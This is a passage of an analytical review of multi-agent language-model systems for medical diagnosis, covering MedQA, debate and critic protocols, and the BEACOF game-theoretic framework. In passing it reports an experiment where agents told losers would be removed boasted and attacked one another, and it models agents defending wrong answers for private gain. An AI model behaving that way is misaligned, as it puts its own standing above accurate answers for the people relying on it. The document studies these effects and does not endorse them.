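# Cooperation and Competition Among Language Model Agents That Must Agree on a Diagnosis

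## How several language models diagnose one case

In multi-agent diagnosis, several large language models, or several copies of one model, work on a single patient's case and return a single answer. Researchers call each participant an agent, and each agent can read and reply to what the others write. The arrangement imitates the hospital case conference, where doctors from different specialties discuss a difficult case in the hope that one will catch what another has missed. Most experiments use multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams because these come with an answer key and a program can mark thousands of them.

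Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, print one such question from MedQA, the collection they assembled. A 57-year-old man has had two months of weakness in his right arm and leg. He keeps falling, and he finds it harder and harder to walk and lift things. His blood pressure is under control, and some of his relatives have had muscle or joint trouble. His right forearm has wasted and the reflexes in that arm are weak. His right leg is stiff, and when the doctor strokes the sole of the foot the big toe turns up, which is called a Babinski sign. A short description of a patient like this is a vignette. The examinee must choose what most likely goes with the cause of the symptoms:

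- A. the immune-gene variant HLA-B8
- B. the immune-gene variant HLA-DR2
- C. a mutated SOD1 gene
- D. a mutated SMN1 gene
- E. infection with a virus

The answer is C. The man probably has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys both the nerve cells running from the brain to the spinal cord and those running from the cord to the muscles. SOD1 mutations cause some inherited cases.

Two of the distractors, the wrong options written to look plausible, each fit several of the findings. SMN1 mutations (option D) cause spinal muscular atrophy, which fits the weakness, the wasted forearm, the weak reflexes and the family history. But that disease spares the pathway from the brain, and an upturned toe means that pathway is damaged. HLA-DR2 (option B) is associated with multiple sclerosis, which fits the weakness, the falls, the stiff leg and the toe, but the wasted forearm and its weak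 reflexes count against it. An agent that starts from the arm can therefore cite true findings for D, and one that starts from the leg can do the same for B.

### Where the questions come from

MedQA draws on medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, including mock exams that were free online. It has 12,723 questions in English, and researchers usually test on the 1,273 that Jin and colleagues set aside for testing. Nearly all the English questions are about a patient. In a sample of 100, only two asked for an isolated fact. To stay within fair-use law, the team deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, so the common version has four options. Some experiments keep five. *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does so with a sample of 200 questions.

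The National Board of Medical Examiners, which develops questions for the US licensing exam, publishes a guide that covers how to write good distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. NBME (2021) tells writers to make every option the same kind of thing (all diagnoses, for example, and not a mixture of diagnoses and germs) and to make the distractors plausible enough to attract an examinee who does not know the answer. Distractors need not be completely wrong. One sample question describes a man with four days of spreading weakness after a cold. The answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, and NBME ranks the four distractors by likelihood, with polymyositis the most likely and poliomyelitis the least. Experts should agree on the order of the options, and the examinee has to choose the most likely one.

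NBME advises question writers to check, after the exam, which examinees chose each option. If nobody picked a distractor, it needs rewriting. If the strongest examinees preferred a distractor to the official answer, the question may have two right answers. This matters for groups of agents too, because an agent that sticks to an answer other than the official one is occasionally right.

Exam writers design wrong options to mislead human students, but language models have different weak spots. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, replaced the wrong options in six question sets. They started from the medical terms in a question, followed links in a large database of medical facts to related terms that were not the answer, and had a model use those links to write new wrong options. On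 MedQA, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 fell from 85% to 70%. When the model wrote the wrong options without the database, accuracy fell to 65%. Part of the drop is an artefact if a doctor could defend some of the new options. Still, the vignettes and right answers had not changed, so a MedQA score depends heavily on the choice of wrong answers.

### What a high score means now

When Jin and colleagues published MedQA, their best system got 36.7% of the English questions right, against 25% for guessing. That gap has closed and then some. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models in September 2026, and the best two, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, each scored 94.7%. The human expert figure is 87%. Anthropic had no model among the fourteen and Google only its two small medical ones, so the ceiling may be higher. (An earlier comparison, *MedPRMBench* (2026),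 put GPT-5.4 at 92.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 87.4%.)

A model with 94.7% accuracy misses about 68 of the 1,273 questions, and would miss about eleven in a sample of 200. A protocol that lets several such models talk to each other can raise accuracy only by correcting those few misses, and a gain of one or two questions is noise. This is the main reason researchers have moved to harder question sets.

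Models may also score well on MedQA because they have memorized some of its questions, which have been public for six years. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this on MedQA and two similar sets by showing models only the answer options and asking for the question. The top models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions. Models scored 7.4 points higher on average on the questions they could reconstruct, but most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct.

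Exam questions also list five options, which a doctor with a new patient doesn't have. NBME's rule is that a well-prepared examinee should be able to answer with the options covered. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, the mean accuracy of twelve models across three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that fall probably comes from the marking. Without options, a model might well answer the ALS question with C9orf72, which is a more common genetic cause of the disease than SOD1 in people of European descent. A grader with "SOD1" on the answer sheet would likely mark that wrong. But every model lost at least about 24 percentage points, which seems too much for marking alone to explain.

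Answer options change the task for a group of agents more than they seem to. With options, an agent can reach the right diagnosis by ruling out the others. Without them, an agent has to think of the right diagnosis before any agent can defend it, and the group needs a way to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had this second problem in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, when their automatic grader rejected "primary Sjögren's syndrome with lymphomatous transformation" because the answer sheet listed only the syndrome. A doctor who reviewed the case accepted the longer answer because the patient's night sweats supported it.

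The harder test sets are made difficult in different ways. MedXpertQA keeps the multiple-choice form but aims at specialist level. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 scored 22% on it and Gemini 2.5 Flash 30%. Replacing the wrong options with machine-made ones, which was meant to make the questions harder, raised DeepSeek V3's score to 30%, so the original distractors were harder. The hard set of MedAgentsBench collects questions from older benchmarks that most models had got wrong. DiagnosisArena drops the options and uses 1,113 complex case reports from ten medical journals. Yuan and colleagues report that o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 reached at most about 46% on it. On the 165 cases from 2024 that they used in their own tests, o4-mini working alone put the right diagnosis first 32% of the time. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores show how much room for improvement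 the sets left at the time and don't measure what the best models can do today.

### Who speaks, who sees what, who decides

The group's protocol is the set of rules that fix these three things. Most of the well-known protocols date from 2023 and 2024 and were designed around models that have long been surpassed, but later studies still use them for comparison.

In CAMEL (2023), two agents cooperate through role-play. One gives instructions and the other carries them out, and each reads everything the other writes. Neither is assigned to object, and the answer is whatever they arrive at.

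At the other extreme, Multi-Agent Debate (MAD) requires two agents to take opposite sides and answer each other's arguments in turn, with the whole exchange visible to them. A third agent, the judge, reads the debate and decides the answer.

ReConcile (2024) has different language models discuss a question. Each model first answers alone and states how confident it is. It then reads the others' answers, reasons and confidence levels, and may revise its own. A vote weighted by confidence decides the final answer.

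MedAgents introduced specialist roles, such as neurologist and geneticist. Each agent writes an analysis of the case in its role, a summary report circulates until all the agents approve it, and the final answer comes from that report.

*MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) added a triage step, in which a moderator agent rates the case as low, moderate or high in complexity and a recruiter agent picks agents to suit that rating. A low-complexity case goes to a single agent. For a moderate-complexity case, a team talks in rounds, with each member choosing whom to address, and the moderator gives feedback when they disagree. A high-complexity case passes through a chain of teams that write reports for one another. In both moderate- and high-complexity cases, a separate decision-maker reads the conversation or the reports and gives the answer.

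Yuan and colleagues used a more recent method, MAC (Multi-Agent Conversation), with models from three companies. Three doctor agents speak in a fixed order. Each reads the full conversation and the supervisor's latest feedback, then submits a ranked list of up to ten diagnoses with brief reasons. The supervisor, also an agent, ends the discussion when the list has settled or after thirteen turns, and gives the group's answer in its closing message.

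In ReConcile and MedAgents, every agent commits to an opinion before reading anyone else's, but in MAC only the first doctor does. The third doctor speaks after seeing two colleagues' lists, so if it agrees with them, we can't tell whether it would have reached that diagnosis alone.

### Shared and opposed interests

Whether agents in such a group cooperate or compete depends, in game theory, on their payoffs: what each of them gains or loses from each outcome. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, survey the field in these terms. In a common-interest setting the payoffs coincide fully, so whatever is best for one agent is best for all. In a zero-sum setting one agent's gain is the other's loss. A mixed-motive setting lies in between, and Hao and colleagues write the payoff of agent *i* as

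$$u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)\, v^{\text{col}}$$

where $v_i^{\text{self}}$ is what the agent gains privately, $v^{\text{col}}$ is what the team gains, and $\alpha_i$, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on the private part.

In this example, two agents answer the ALS question. Agent 1 has proposed SOD1, agent 2 has proposed SMN1, and the group must settle on one of the two. The team payoff is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent's private payoff is 1 if its own proposal wins and −1 if the other's does. The table lists agent 1's payoff first, and its mixed-motive column weights the team and private payoffs equally ($\alpha = ½$).

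| Group's final answer | Common-interest | Mixed-motive | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOD1 (right, agent 1's proposal) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| SMN1 (wrong, agent 2's proposal) | 0, 0 | −½, ½ | −1, 1 |

In the common-interest column, agent 2 gains by giving way as soon as it detects its mistake. In the zero-sum column, it should never give way, whatever the evidence. In the mixed case, its best choice depends on the weight α. Agent 2 gets 1 − 2α if the group answers correctly and α if it does not, so it does better by defending its mistake when α is above one third. Below that, losing the argument still reduces its payoff, but it gets more from a correct group answer than from a wrong one.

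A language model has payoffs of this kind only if they come from its training, its instructions or the way the group is scored. Researchers who study diagnosis disagree about which kind of payoffs the agents have and what to do about it. Fang and colleagues class MedQA as a mixed setting, in which agents must work together to find the diagnosis and compete to eliminate the distractors, and they want agents to switch between the two as the discussion goes on. Others think the usual problem is premature consensus, in which agents agree before anyone has examined the rival diagnoses, and they would instruct one agent, an assigned critic, to challenge whatever answer is emerging. A third group holds that the agents share a single goal and mostly risk copying one another's mistakes. These researchers would have each agent answer alone and then pool the answers, for instance by a plurality vote,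 in which the option with the most votes wins even without a majority.

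## The view that agents must switch between cooperation and competition

Fang and colleagues want agents that can both cooperate and compete, because they see a way for a group to fail if its agents only do one. Agents that always cooperate tend to accept one another's mistakes, so a plausible wrong diagnosis from one agent soon becomes the group's diagnosis. Fang and colleagues call this groupthink. Agents that always compete keep attacking each other's answers and never combine what each got right, so the group ends in deadlock.

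The ALS question shows why the idea is attractive. An agent that has noticed only the wasted forearm needs another agent to bring up the toe, and cooperation is enough for that. But if the first agent has already made a good case for an SMN1 mutation, the second has to argue against it. An agent instructed to build consensus may well mention the toe in passing and then agree.

Nobody can schedule a challenge in advance, because challenging a correct first answer wastes a round and may lead the group to abandon it. Fang and colleagues therefore want each agent to decide during the discussion whether to challenge a peer, based on how capable its peers seem. This is circular, because the decision depends on an estimate of the peer's ability, and that estimate depends on messages the peer wrote in a cooperative or competitive exchange.

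Their system, BEACOF (belief-driven adaptive collaboration framework), addresses this problem with a concept from game theory, the perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It applies to games with several stages in which the players lack some information about each other. At every stage, each player makes the best move given its current beliefs, and it updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as it observes the others. Nobody can compute such an equilibrium exactly for a free conversation, so BEACOF approximates one. They tested it on mock trials, casual conversation and MedQA.

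*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, June 2025) had already brought a related idea to language models by seeking a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to what it expects of the others. In its system, ECON, several models answer a question without reading each other's answers. A coordinator sends them a short strategy beforehand and combines their answers afterwards. A small trained network attached to each model adjusts how random the model's output is and how strongly it avoids repeating itself. On three sets of maths problems, ECON was more accurate than a three-round debate and used about a fifth fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Letting the models exchange everything raised performance by only 1.1% but increased token use by 42.4%.

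ECON supports the general idea of coordinating models through beliefs, but not switching, because it has no competitive mode. The networks earn rewards for answers that resemble the coordinator's final output, do well on the task and contribute to the collective solution. Xie and colleagues also tested it on commonsense questions and travel planning, but not on medicine.

### One round of BEACOF

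BEACOF consists of the agents who discuss the case and a coordinator, another language model, which scores the discussion. All of them work from prompts alone, without extra training. Each agent has a hidden ability, which Fang and colleagues represent as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each relevant skill, such as logic. The ability stays the same throughout, but the other agents can't see it. Each of them therefore keeps an estimate of it, together with a number for how much confidence the estimate deserves. Both start at 0.5. A round then goes like this:

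1. The coordinator reads the conversation so far and gives each agent three payoffs from 0 to 10, one for each mode it could adopt. In cooperation, an agent combines information and builds consensus. In competition, it argues critically and exposes errors. In the blend, which Fang and colleagues call coopetition, it agrees in part and rebuts the rest.
2. The coordinator predicts how likely each agent is to choose each mode, and sends the payoffs and predictions to everyone.
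3. Each agent picks its best response, the mode with the highest expected payoff given what the others will probably do. It gets there by reasoning in words, without an explicit calculation.
4. The agent writes a message in that mode.
5. The coordinator marks the message from 0 to 1 on each skill and attaches a confidence, also from 0 to 1, to each mark.
6. Every other agent uses the marks to update its estimate of the agent that wrote the message.

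The discussion ends when at least one agent's estimates of its peers have changed by less than 0.05 for three rounds in a row, or after four rounds. BEACOF then draws its answer from the whole conversation. The 0.05 rule cannot take effect before the end of round three, so it saves at most one round, and only if an agent's estimates have barely changed since the start. It also tests whether agents' estimates of their peers have settled, which can happen while the agents still disagree about the patient.

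The payoffs are also odd, because what an agent gains from a move in a game normally depends on what the others do. Two agents with three modes each can produce nine combinations, so a full payoff table would give each agent nine payoffs, but the coordinator is prompted to give only three per agent. If agent B gets 4 for cooperation, 6 for competition and 8 for the blend, its best response is the blend whatever agent A is likely to do, and the predictions from step 2 don't affect the choice. They could still matter if agent B considered them in its reasoning and departed from the numbers. Otherwise agent B takes the mode that the coordinator scored highest, and the running system uses very little of the game theory.

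### How an agent's estimate of a peer changes

The update in step 6 is a weighted average. If *b* is an agent's current estimate of a peer and ω its confidence in that estimate, and the coordinator gives the peer's new message the mark *e* with confidence $\omega_e$, then the new values are

$$b' = \frac{\omega b + \omega_e e}{\omega + \omega_e}, \qquad \omega' = \lambda\omega + \omega_e$$

The forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the old confidence a little in every round so that recent messages count for more.

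For example, agent B's opinion of agent A might start with *b* and ω both at 0.5. Agent A writes a poor message, and the coordinator marks it 0.2 with confidence 0.8. The new estimate is (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.32, which is more than a third lower. With λ at 0.9, agent B's confidence rises to 1.25, so a second mark of 0.2 has less effect and lowers the estimate to 0.27.

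In a larger group, every other agent starts from the same 0.5 and receives the same marks for agent A, so with a common λ they all reach the same estimate. This estimate, which Fang and colleagues call an agent's belief about a peer, is the coordinator's average mark for that peer, weighted towards recent rounds. It includes no judgement by the agents themselves. If the coordinator is wrong about agent A, all the estimates are wrong in the same way.

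### The polycystic ovary case

Fang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a MedQA case. Agent A settles early on polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a common hormonal disorder that often causes irregular periods and raised levels of male hormones. The diagnosis fits the most obvious part of the patient's history, but agent A has overlooked details that count against it. Agent B agrees, and the two agents reinforce each other. By the second round, the coordinator detects that the exchange is adding almost nothing new. Agent B's estimate of agent A falls sharply, and agent B moves from cooperation to the blend. It rechecks the premise it had accepted, and the group reaches the right answer.

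This is how the system should work, and simple cooperation could easily have left both agents agreeing on PCOS. But Fang and colleagues chose the case, and they don't report how often a switch corrected a wrong diagnosis or disrupted a right one. Those counts matter because the trigger relies on repetition, and two agents that were right from the start will also run out of new things to say by the second round. The system therefore has to rely on the coordinator's marks to distinguish a correct consensus from a false one.

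The coordinator is a language model that reads the same vignette, so a distractor that misleads the agents can mislead it too. If it accepts PCOS, it will tend to rate agent A highly, agent B's estimate will rise, and nothing will prompt the dissent. If it can tell that PCOS is wrong, it could answer the question itself instead of rating the agents.

Fang and colleagues could reply that checking an argument is easier than finding a diagnosis. A grader doesn't need to know about SOD1 to notice that an argument for SMN1 leaves the upturned toe unexplained. This is a good reply, probably their best, and it can be tested. If it is right, the coordinator should give clearly lower marks to messages that defend a distractor than to messages that defend the right answer, but Fang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

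Experiments with similar judges are not very encouraging. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) had two agents debate general-knowledge and commonsense questions for five rounds before a judge, also a language model, chose between their answers. When the agents initially disagreed and one of them was right, the judge gave a wrong answer in 36% to 46% of cases, depending on the models and the questions. Choosing randomly between the two opening answers would be wrong in 50%. The judges' failures also tended to go together with copying a debater's answer without independent reasoning.

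Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, found a similar weakness when they examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 17 of them, an agent gave the right answer at some point, but the final selection missed it.

Scoring agents after every round can even make them less accurate. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four agents, which ran on leading models of mid-2025, that the losers would be removed from the platform. They then added a fair judge that scored each proposal and gave advice in every round. The agents boasted and attacked each other less, but their accuracy on a set of hard search questions fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the feedback made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that such questions need. This result may not apply to BEACOF, because its coordinator doesn't threaten the agents and diagnosis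 is a different task from web search, but it is a reason not to assume that agents who behave better will answer more accurately.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Fang and colleagues prove that the agents' estimates stabilize. If the discussion went on indefinitely, the confidence ω would approach a constant, the average confidence of a new mark divided by 1 − λ. Each new mark would then move the estimate about 1 − λ of the way toward that mark, and the estimate would stay close to the peer's true ability. The variance of the remaining error is at most proportional to (1 − λ)σ², where σ² is the variance of the marks. A λ close to 1 therefore makes the estimates steadier but slower to respond when a peer starts making mistakes.

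The proof assumes that the marks are unbiased, meaning that the coordinator's errors average out to zero. Random errors do, but a good distractor pushes the marks in the same direction every time. If agent A deserves 0.4 and a coordinator that has also mistaken the case for PCOS gives it 0.8 on average, the estimate settles near 0.8 as smoothly as it would have settled near 0.4. Convergence therefore means that the estimates will stop moving much, but doesn't guarantee that they will be right in the cases where the group most needs them.

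The convergence result describes the long run, but BEACOF stops after four rounds. If λ is 0.9 and every mark comes with confidence 0.8, ω converges to 8 but has reached only about 3.1 when the discussion ends. Fang and colleagues might answer that they don't need the limit, because a sharp drop after one bad message is enough to set off a challenge, and the formula produces that drop in the first round. That seems right, but if so, the convergence proof doesn't explain why the system works.

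Even perfect marks would measure only a peer's ability, not the likelihood of each diagnosis. BEACOF does not keep a probability for each diagnosis, so it has none to lower for SMN1 when somebody mentions the toe. A peer of any ability can be right or wrong about a particular patient. In the experiments, all the agents in a group also ran on the same model and differed only in their prompts. Their true abilities are unlikely to have differed much, so the marks probably reflected the quality of each agent's latest messages more than any lasting skill.

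A low estimate can still prompt an agent to re-examine a peer's argument, and for this it only has to be low at the right moments. But it doesn't identify the error. Agent B still had to work out what was wrong with the PCOS diagnosis, and a model that lacks the relevant medical knowledge will not gain it by switching between cooperation and competition.

### Regret and ablations

Fang and colleagues measured regret to show that the agents come close to an equilibrium. Regret is the payoff of the best mode an agent could have chosen minus the payoff of the mode it chose. They write that average regret remains below 0.5 on a payoff scale of 0 to 10, but three of the nine averages in their table are higher.

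| Model | Court debate | Casual conversation | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.772 | 0.404 | 0.190 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.535 | 0.742 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.446 | 0.251 | 0.031 |

The mean of all nine is 0.38, which may be the intended figure. The paper also states that larger models consistently have lower regret, but in casual conversation the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the smaller Llama. The slip matters little for diagnosis, because none of the three high figures comes from medicine, where regret was lowest.

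It matters much more that the payoffs come from the coordinator. Low regret means that the agents saw the coordinator's scores and chose the modes it had scored highest, but those modes may not lead to the right diagnosis. Gemma has the lowest regret in the table, 0.012 out of a possible 10, but BEACOF with Gemma answered only 55.5% of the MedQA questions correctly.

The ablations, in which Fang and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, are better evidence because they measure results on the task itself. Without estimates of their peers, the agents relied only on immediate payoffs, and their score for citing the correct legal articles in court debates fell from 16.87 to 10.58. When the agents had to stay in one mode throughout, the diversity of their casual conversation fell from 36.85 to 32.48. Both parts therefore seem to affect the results. A defender of BEACOF can fairly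 say that criticisms of its theory are irrelevant if the estimates and the switching improve results, and that many useful systems use loose approximations.

But these tests used only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three models, and the two drops that Fang and colleagues single out come from law and small talk. Varying the mode naturally makes conversation more varied, which has no obvious bearing on whether a group can reject a distractor. A more informative experiment would keep the switches but make them at random. If random switches worked as well in medicine, the benefit would come from having the agents take a second, more critical look, and the estimates of peers would be unnecessary.

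### Whether a fixed mixture would do

The argument for switching also depends on the claim that fixed modes fail in the way Fang and colleagues describe. Groupthink is well documented. In 65 of the 100 failed debates that Li and colleagues examined, the agents had reinforced each other's mistaken assumptions. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from three small models. On commonsense questions, every group did 0.8 to 8 percentage points worse after discussion than with a simple vote on the opening answers.

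The evidence for deadlock is thinner. Fang and colleagues cite Wynn and colleagues for it, but that paper reports nearly the opposite, that agents favour agreement over challenging flawed reasoning. Fixed competition does perform badly. When Li and colleagues ran MAD, a protocol with two opposing debaters and a judge, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 79.2% alone to 70.6%. But the judge in MAD always gives an answer, so the group has one even if the debaters reach a stalemate. Li and colleagues suspect that the forced objections add noise and derail the reasoning. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the threat of removal lowered accuracy on the search questions from 24% to 20% even before a judge came in, and the agents seemed more distracted than deadlocked, drifting off topic about twice as often.

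Yao and colleagues found some support for the idea that if both extremes are bad, something in between should be better. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who puts harmony first, and tried every pairing. Pairs of peacemakers were among the worst, and many of the best groups mixed the two types, but the gains were tiny. For two copies of Qwen3-32B on commonsense questions, the best pairing reached 83.87%, against 83.62% with no such prompts and 85.5% for one copy working alone. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best. The roles stayed fixed throughout, so any benefit from mixing them did not come from switching.

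Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) had tried an even simpler alternative in *Should we be going MAD?*. They ran MAD on GPT-3.5 and instructed the objecting agent to agree with the other agent a set percentage of the time. On 376 questions from the US licensing exam, raising that percentage improved accuracy by about 15%. Setting it to 90% moved MAD from worst to best among the protocols they compared on the full MedQA test. On 50 arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, however, more disagreement gave better results.

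This weakens the case for BEACOF, because one sentence in a prompt, with a number tuned once, achieved much of what BEACOF's more complex method is meant to do. But the arithmetic problems also give Fang and colleagues their best argument. Some patients are like those problems in that the obvious diagnosis is wrong, and a hospital doesn't know beforehand which patients these are. A fixed setting can't adjust for them. It may also need tuning again for each new model, because the setting that Smit and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B. A system that could recognise the deceptive cases as they came up would do better than any fixed setting. The results so far don't show that BEACOF can do this, since on MedQA it did no better than CAMEL, whose agents always cooperate.

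## The view that groups need an assigned critic

BEACOF leaves each agent to decide when to challenge a peer. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, assign this task to one agent because they found that the others rarely do it. They call it silent agreement when agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing, criticising or checking it. This can happen even when the agents start with different answers, as in the paper's opening example, where nobody speaks up in the discussion and the group returns a wrong diagnosis.

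*MedAgentsBench* (Tang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows the harm, in which a patient has a bone infection after a cat bite. Cats carry the bacterium *Pasteurella*, so the right treatment is ampicillin–sulbactam. Three personas, all played by one model, reasoned that a serious bone infection suggests drug-resistant staphylococcus and chose vancomycin. When the system merged their answers, their agreement reinforced the mistake. A model that repeatedly reviewed its own answer found the right drug. The case therefore supports requiring criticism, but perhaps not assigning it to a separate critic.

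A simpler remedy would be to remind every agent that only right answers count. Wynn and colleagues tried this by promising agents a payoff for each correct answer. The promise did not significantly reduce how often agents switched from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they switched more often.

### How the critic works

Wang and colleagues call their critic the Catfish Agent, after the practice of putting a catfish in a tank of sardines to keep them moving. As in MDAgents, a moderator first grades the difficulty of the case. The grades here are basic, intermediate and advanced, and the critic gets more freedom in harder cases.

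In a basic case, the moderator answers alone and the critic reviews the answer. One patient was 28 weeks pregnant, short of breath, and had chest pain when she breathed in. The moderator suspected a blood clot in the lungs and chose a CT scan of the lung arteries. The critic objected that the radiation could harm the fetus and proposed a V/Q scan, which uses a small amount of radioactive material to compare air flow and blood flow in the lungs. The moderator switched to the V/Q scan, which was correct according to the answer key. But the critic's reason was poor, because both scans give the fetus a similarly small dose. The main advantage of the V/Q scan is a lower dose to the mother's breasts. The moderator might also accept a poor reason for switching to a wrong answer.

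In an intermediate case, the moderator recruits several specialists and gives the critic a specialty too. Each specialist writes a diagnosis before the discussion starts. They then take turns responding to one another, while the critic looks for weak arguments and overlooked diagnoses. The discussion ends at a fixed round limit, or earlier if the agents have either agreed or stopped responding and two challenges in a row have changed nothing. The moderator then reads the record and decides.

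An advanced case goes through a chain of teams. The critic moves between teams and chooses its own specialty, and team members must answer its challenges. The moderator can call in another critic before giving the final answer.

The critic's tone also hardens as agreement grows. It asks a gentle question if the agents are starting to converge on weak evidence, asks pointed questions about their assumptions if they have reached a conclusion without good support, and challenges them outright if they have agreed quickly and uncritically. The agents may be right to agree, which is also a problem for BEACOF's trigger. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the moderator's grading to keep the critic restrained in easy cases, but a case with a convincing wrong answer may also look easy.

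### Does silence cause the errors?

Wang and colleagues measured silent agreement on the hard MedQA and PubMedQA questions in Tang and colleagues' collection. PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions about the findings of medical research papers, so it tests reading evidence more than making diagnoses. For each system, the table gives the percentage of all questions that ended in silent agreement and then the percentage of wrong answers that did.

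| System | MedQA, all questions | MedQA, wrong answers | PubMedQA, all questions | PubMedQA, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents | 64.0 | 61.9 | 89.0 | 90.7 |
| MDAgents | 61.0 | 68.1 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| With the critic | 17.0 | 18.0 | 11.0 | 14.3 |

The critic clearly gets agents talking, though partly by design, since one agent now has the job of speaking. The figures for wrong answers are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues take them as evidence that silence is the dominant type of failure, but silence was slightly less common among MedAgents' wrong answers on MedQA than among all its answers, 64% of which were silent. If silence made no difference, the two shares would be equal.

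The table doesn't show that silence is harmless either. When wrong answers make up most of the sample, the two percentages can't differ much. For example, the MDAgents figures for MedQA would fit 72 wrong answers in 100 questions. In that case, 49 of the 61 silent answers would be wrong (80%), against 23 of the other 39 (59%), a large difference that is barely visible in the table.

Wang and colleagues also ran chi-squared tests, which check whether two things occur together more often than chance would explain. They report a significant link between silence and wrong answers for both MDAgents (χ² = 5.3, p = 0.02) and MedAgents (χ² = 5.9, p = 0.015), but they don't give the counts or say which question set they used. The MDAgents result is plausible, because the hypothetical counts above give a χ² of about 5.4. The MedAgents result is puzzling, because on MedQA its silent answers were wrong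 slightly less often than the rest. If they pooled the two sets, that could have produced a link that exists in neither, because PubMedQA was harder and MedAgents was silent more often on it.

Even a solid link would not establish the cause, because a good distractor can fool every agent and leave them nothing to argue about. Comparing runs with and without the critic is a better test. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on the hard MedQA questions, but counted silence only in the cases that the moderator had graded as intermediate.

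| Where the critic takes part | Accuracy, all cases | Silent intermediate cases | Right answers when agents spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 21 of 34 | 5 of 13 |
| With the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 | 6 of 16 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 20 |
| Both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 | 15 of 33 |
| Both, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 | 16 of 29 |

The rise from 36% to 50% is the best evidence for the critic, although with 100 questions it is near the limit of what chance could produce. The five points credited to tone are well within that limit. Without the critic, the agents were right in only 5 of the 13 cases they did discuss, hardly better than their overall accuracy, so discussion may not help much unless an agent contributes something useful. These counts are small, however, and the rows don't compare the same cases, because the moderator graded between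 30 and 43 cases as intermediate depending on the version.

### Accuracy on questions chosen for being hard

Wang and colleagues also ran their system on o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, and compared it with single models on nine sets of hard questions. The system averaged 45.2%, 12.7 points above the best single model, DeepSeek-R1. Because DeepSeek-R1 is a different model from o3-mini, that gap reflects both the critic and the difference between the models. The gap to o3-mini alone is larger, at 17.2 points, but it includes the effects of everything else the group adds besides the critic. Tang and colleagues have since run o3-mini inside other systems, which allows a fairer comparison.

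| How o3-mini answered | MedQA | PubMedQA | Mean of nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 53.0% | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Alone, told to reason step by step | 56.7% | 15.0% | 33.0% |
| As three personas | 61.0% | 16.7% | 34.5% |
| In MedAgents | 58.0% | 16.3% | 32.4% |
| In MDAgents | 58.5% | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| With the critic | 62.0% | 34.0% | 45.2% |

The lead over the three personas averages ten points, but on MedQA it is a single question. Much of the average lead comes from datasets such as PubMedQA.

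The PubMedQA result is less impressive because of how Tang and colleagues chose the hard questions. They kept questions that fewer than half of ten models had answered correctly, and o3-mini was one of the ten. They acknowledge a "potential circularity" in this. On questions that models tend to get wrong, almost anything that makes a group drop its first answer will raise its score, whether or not it comes from a critic. PubMedQA has only three options, so a group could use no medical knowledge, always reject o3-mini's answer and pick one of the other two at random. It would lose the 16% that were right and gain half of the 84% that were wrong, for a score of 42%, compared with the critic's 34%.

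This doesn't explain the result on MedQA, which has four options and where o3-mini starts at 53%. Random switching would cut accuracy to about 16%, so the critic must have been at least somewhat selective. MedQA is therefore the better test of whether criticism helps, and the gain there over other ways of using o3-mini is small.

Some of the older comparisons have also changed. Wang and colleagues emphasise that, with GPT-4o-mini, their system correctly answered 32% of the health questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam. They report 3% for MedAgents and 9% for MDAgents, figures they took from the first version of Tang and colleagues' paper. In the 2026 version, which averages three runs, MedAgents scores 31.3% and MDAgents 32.0%.

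### Other ways of bringing in dissent

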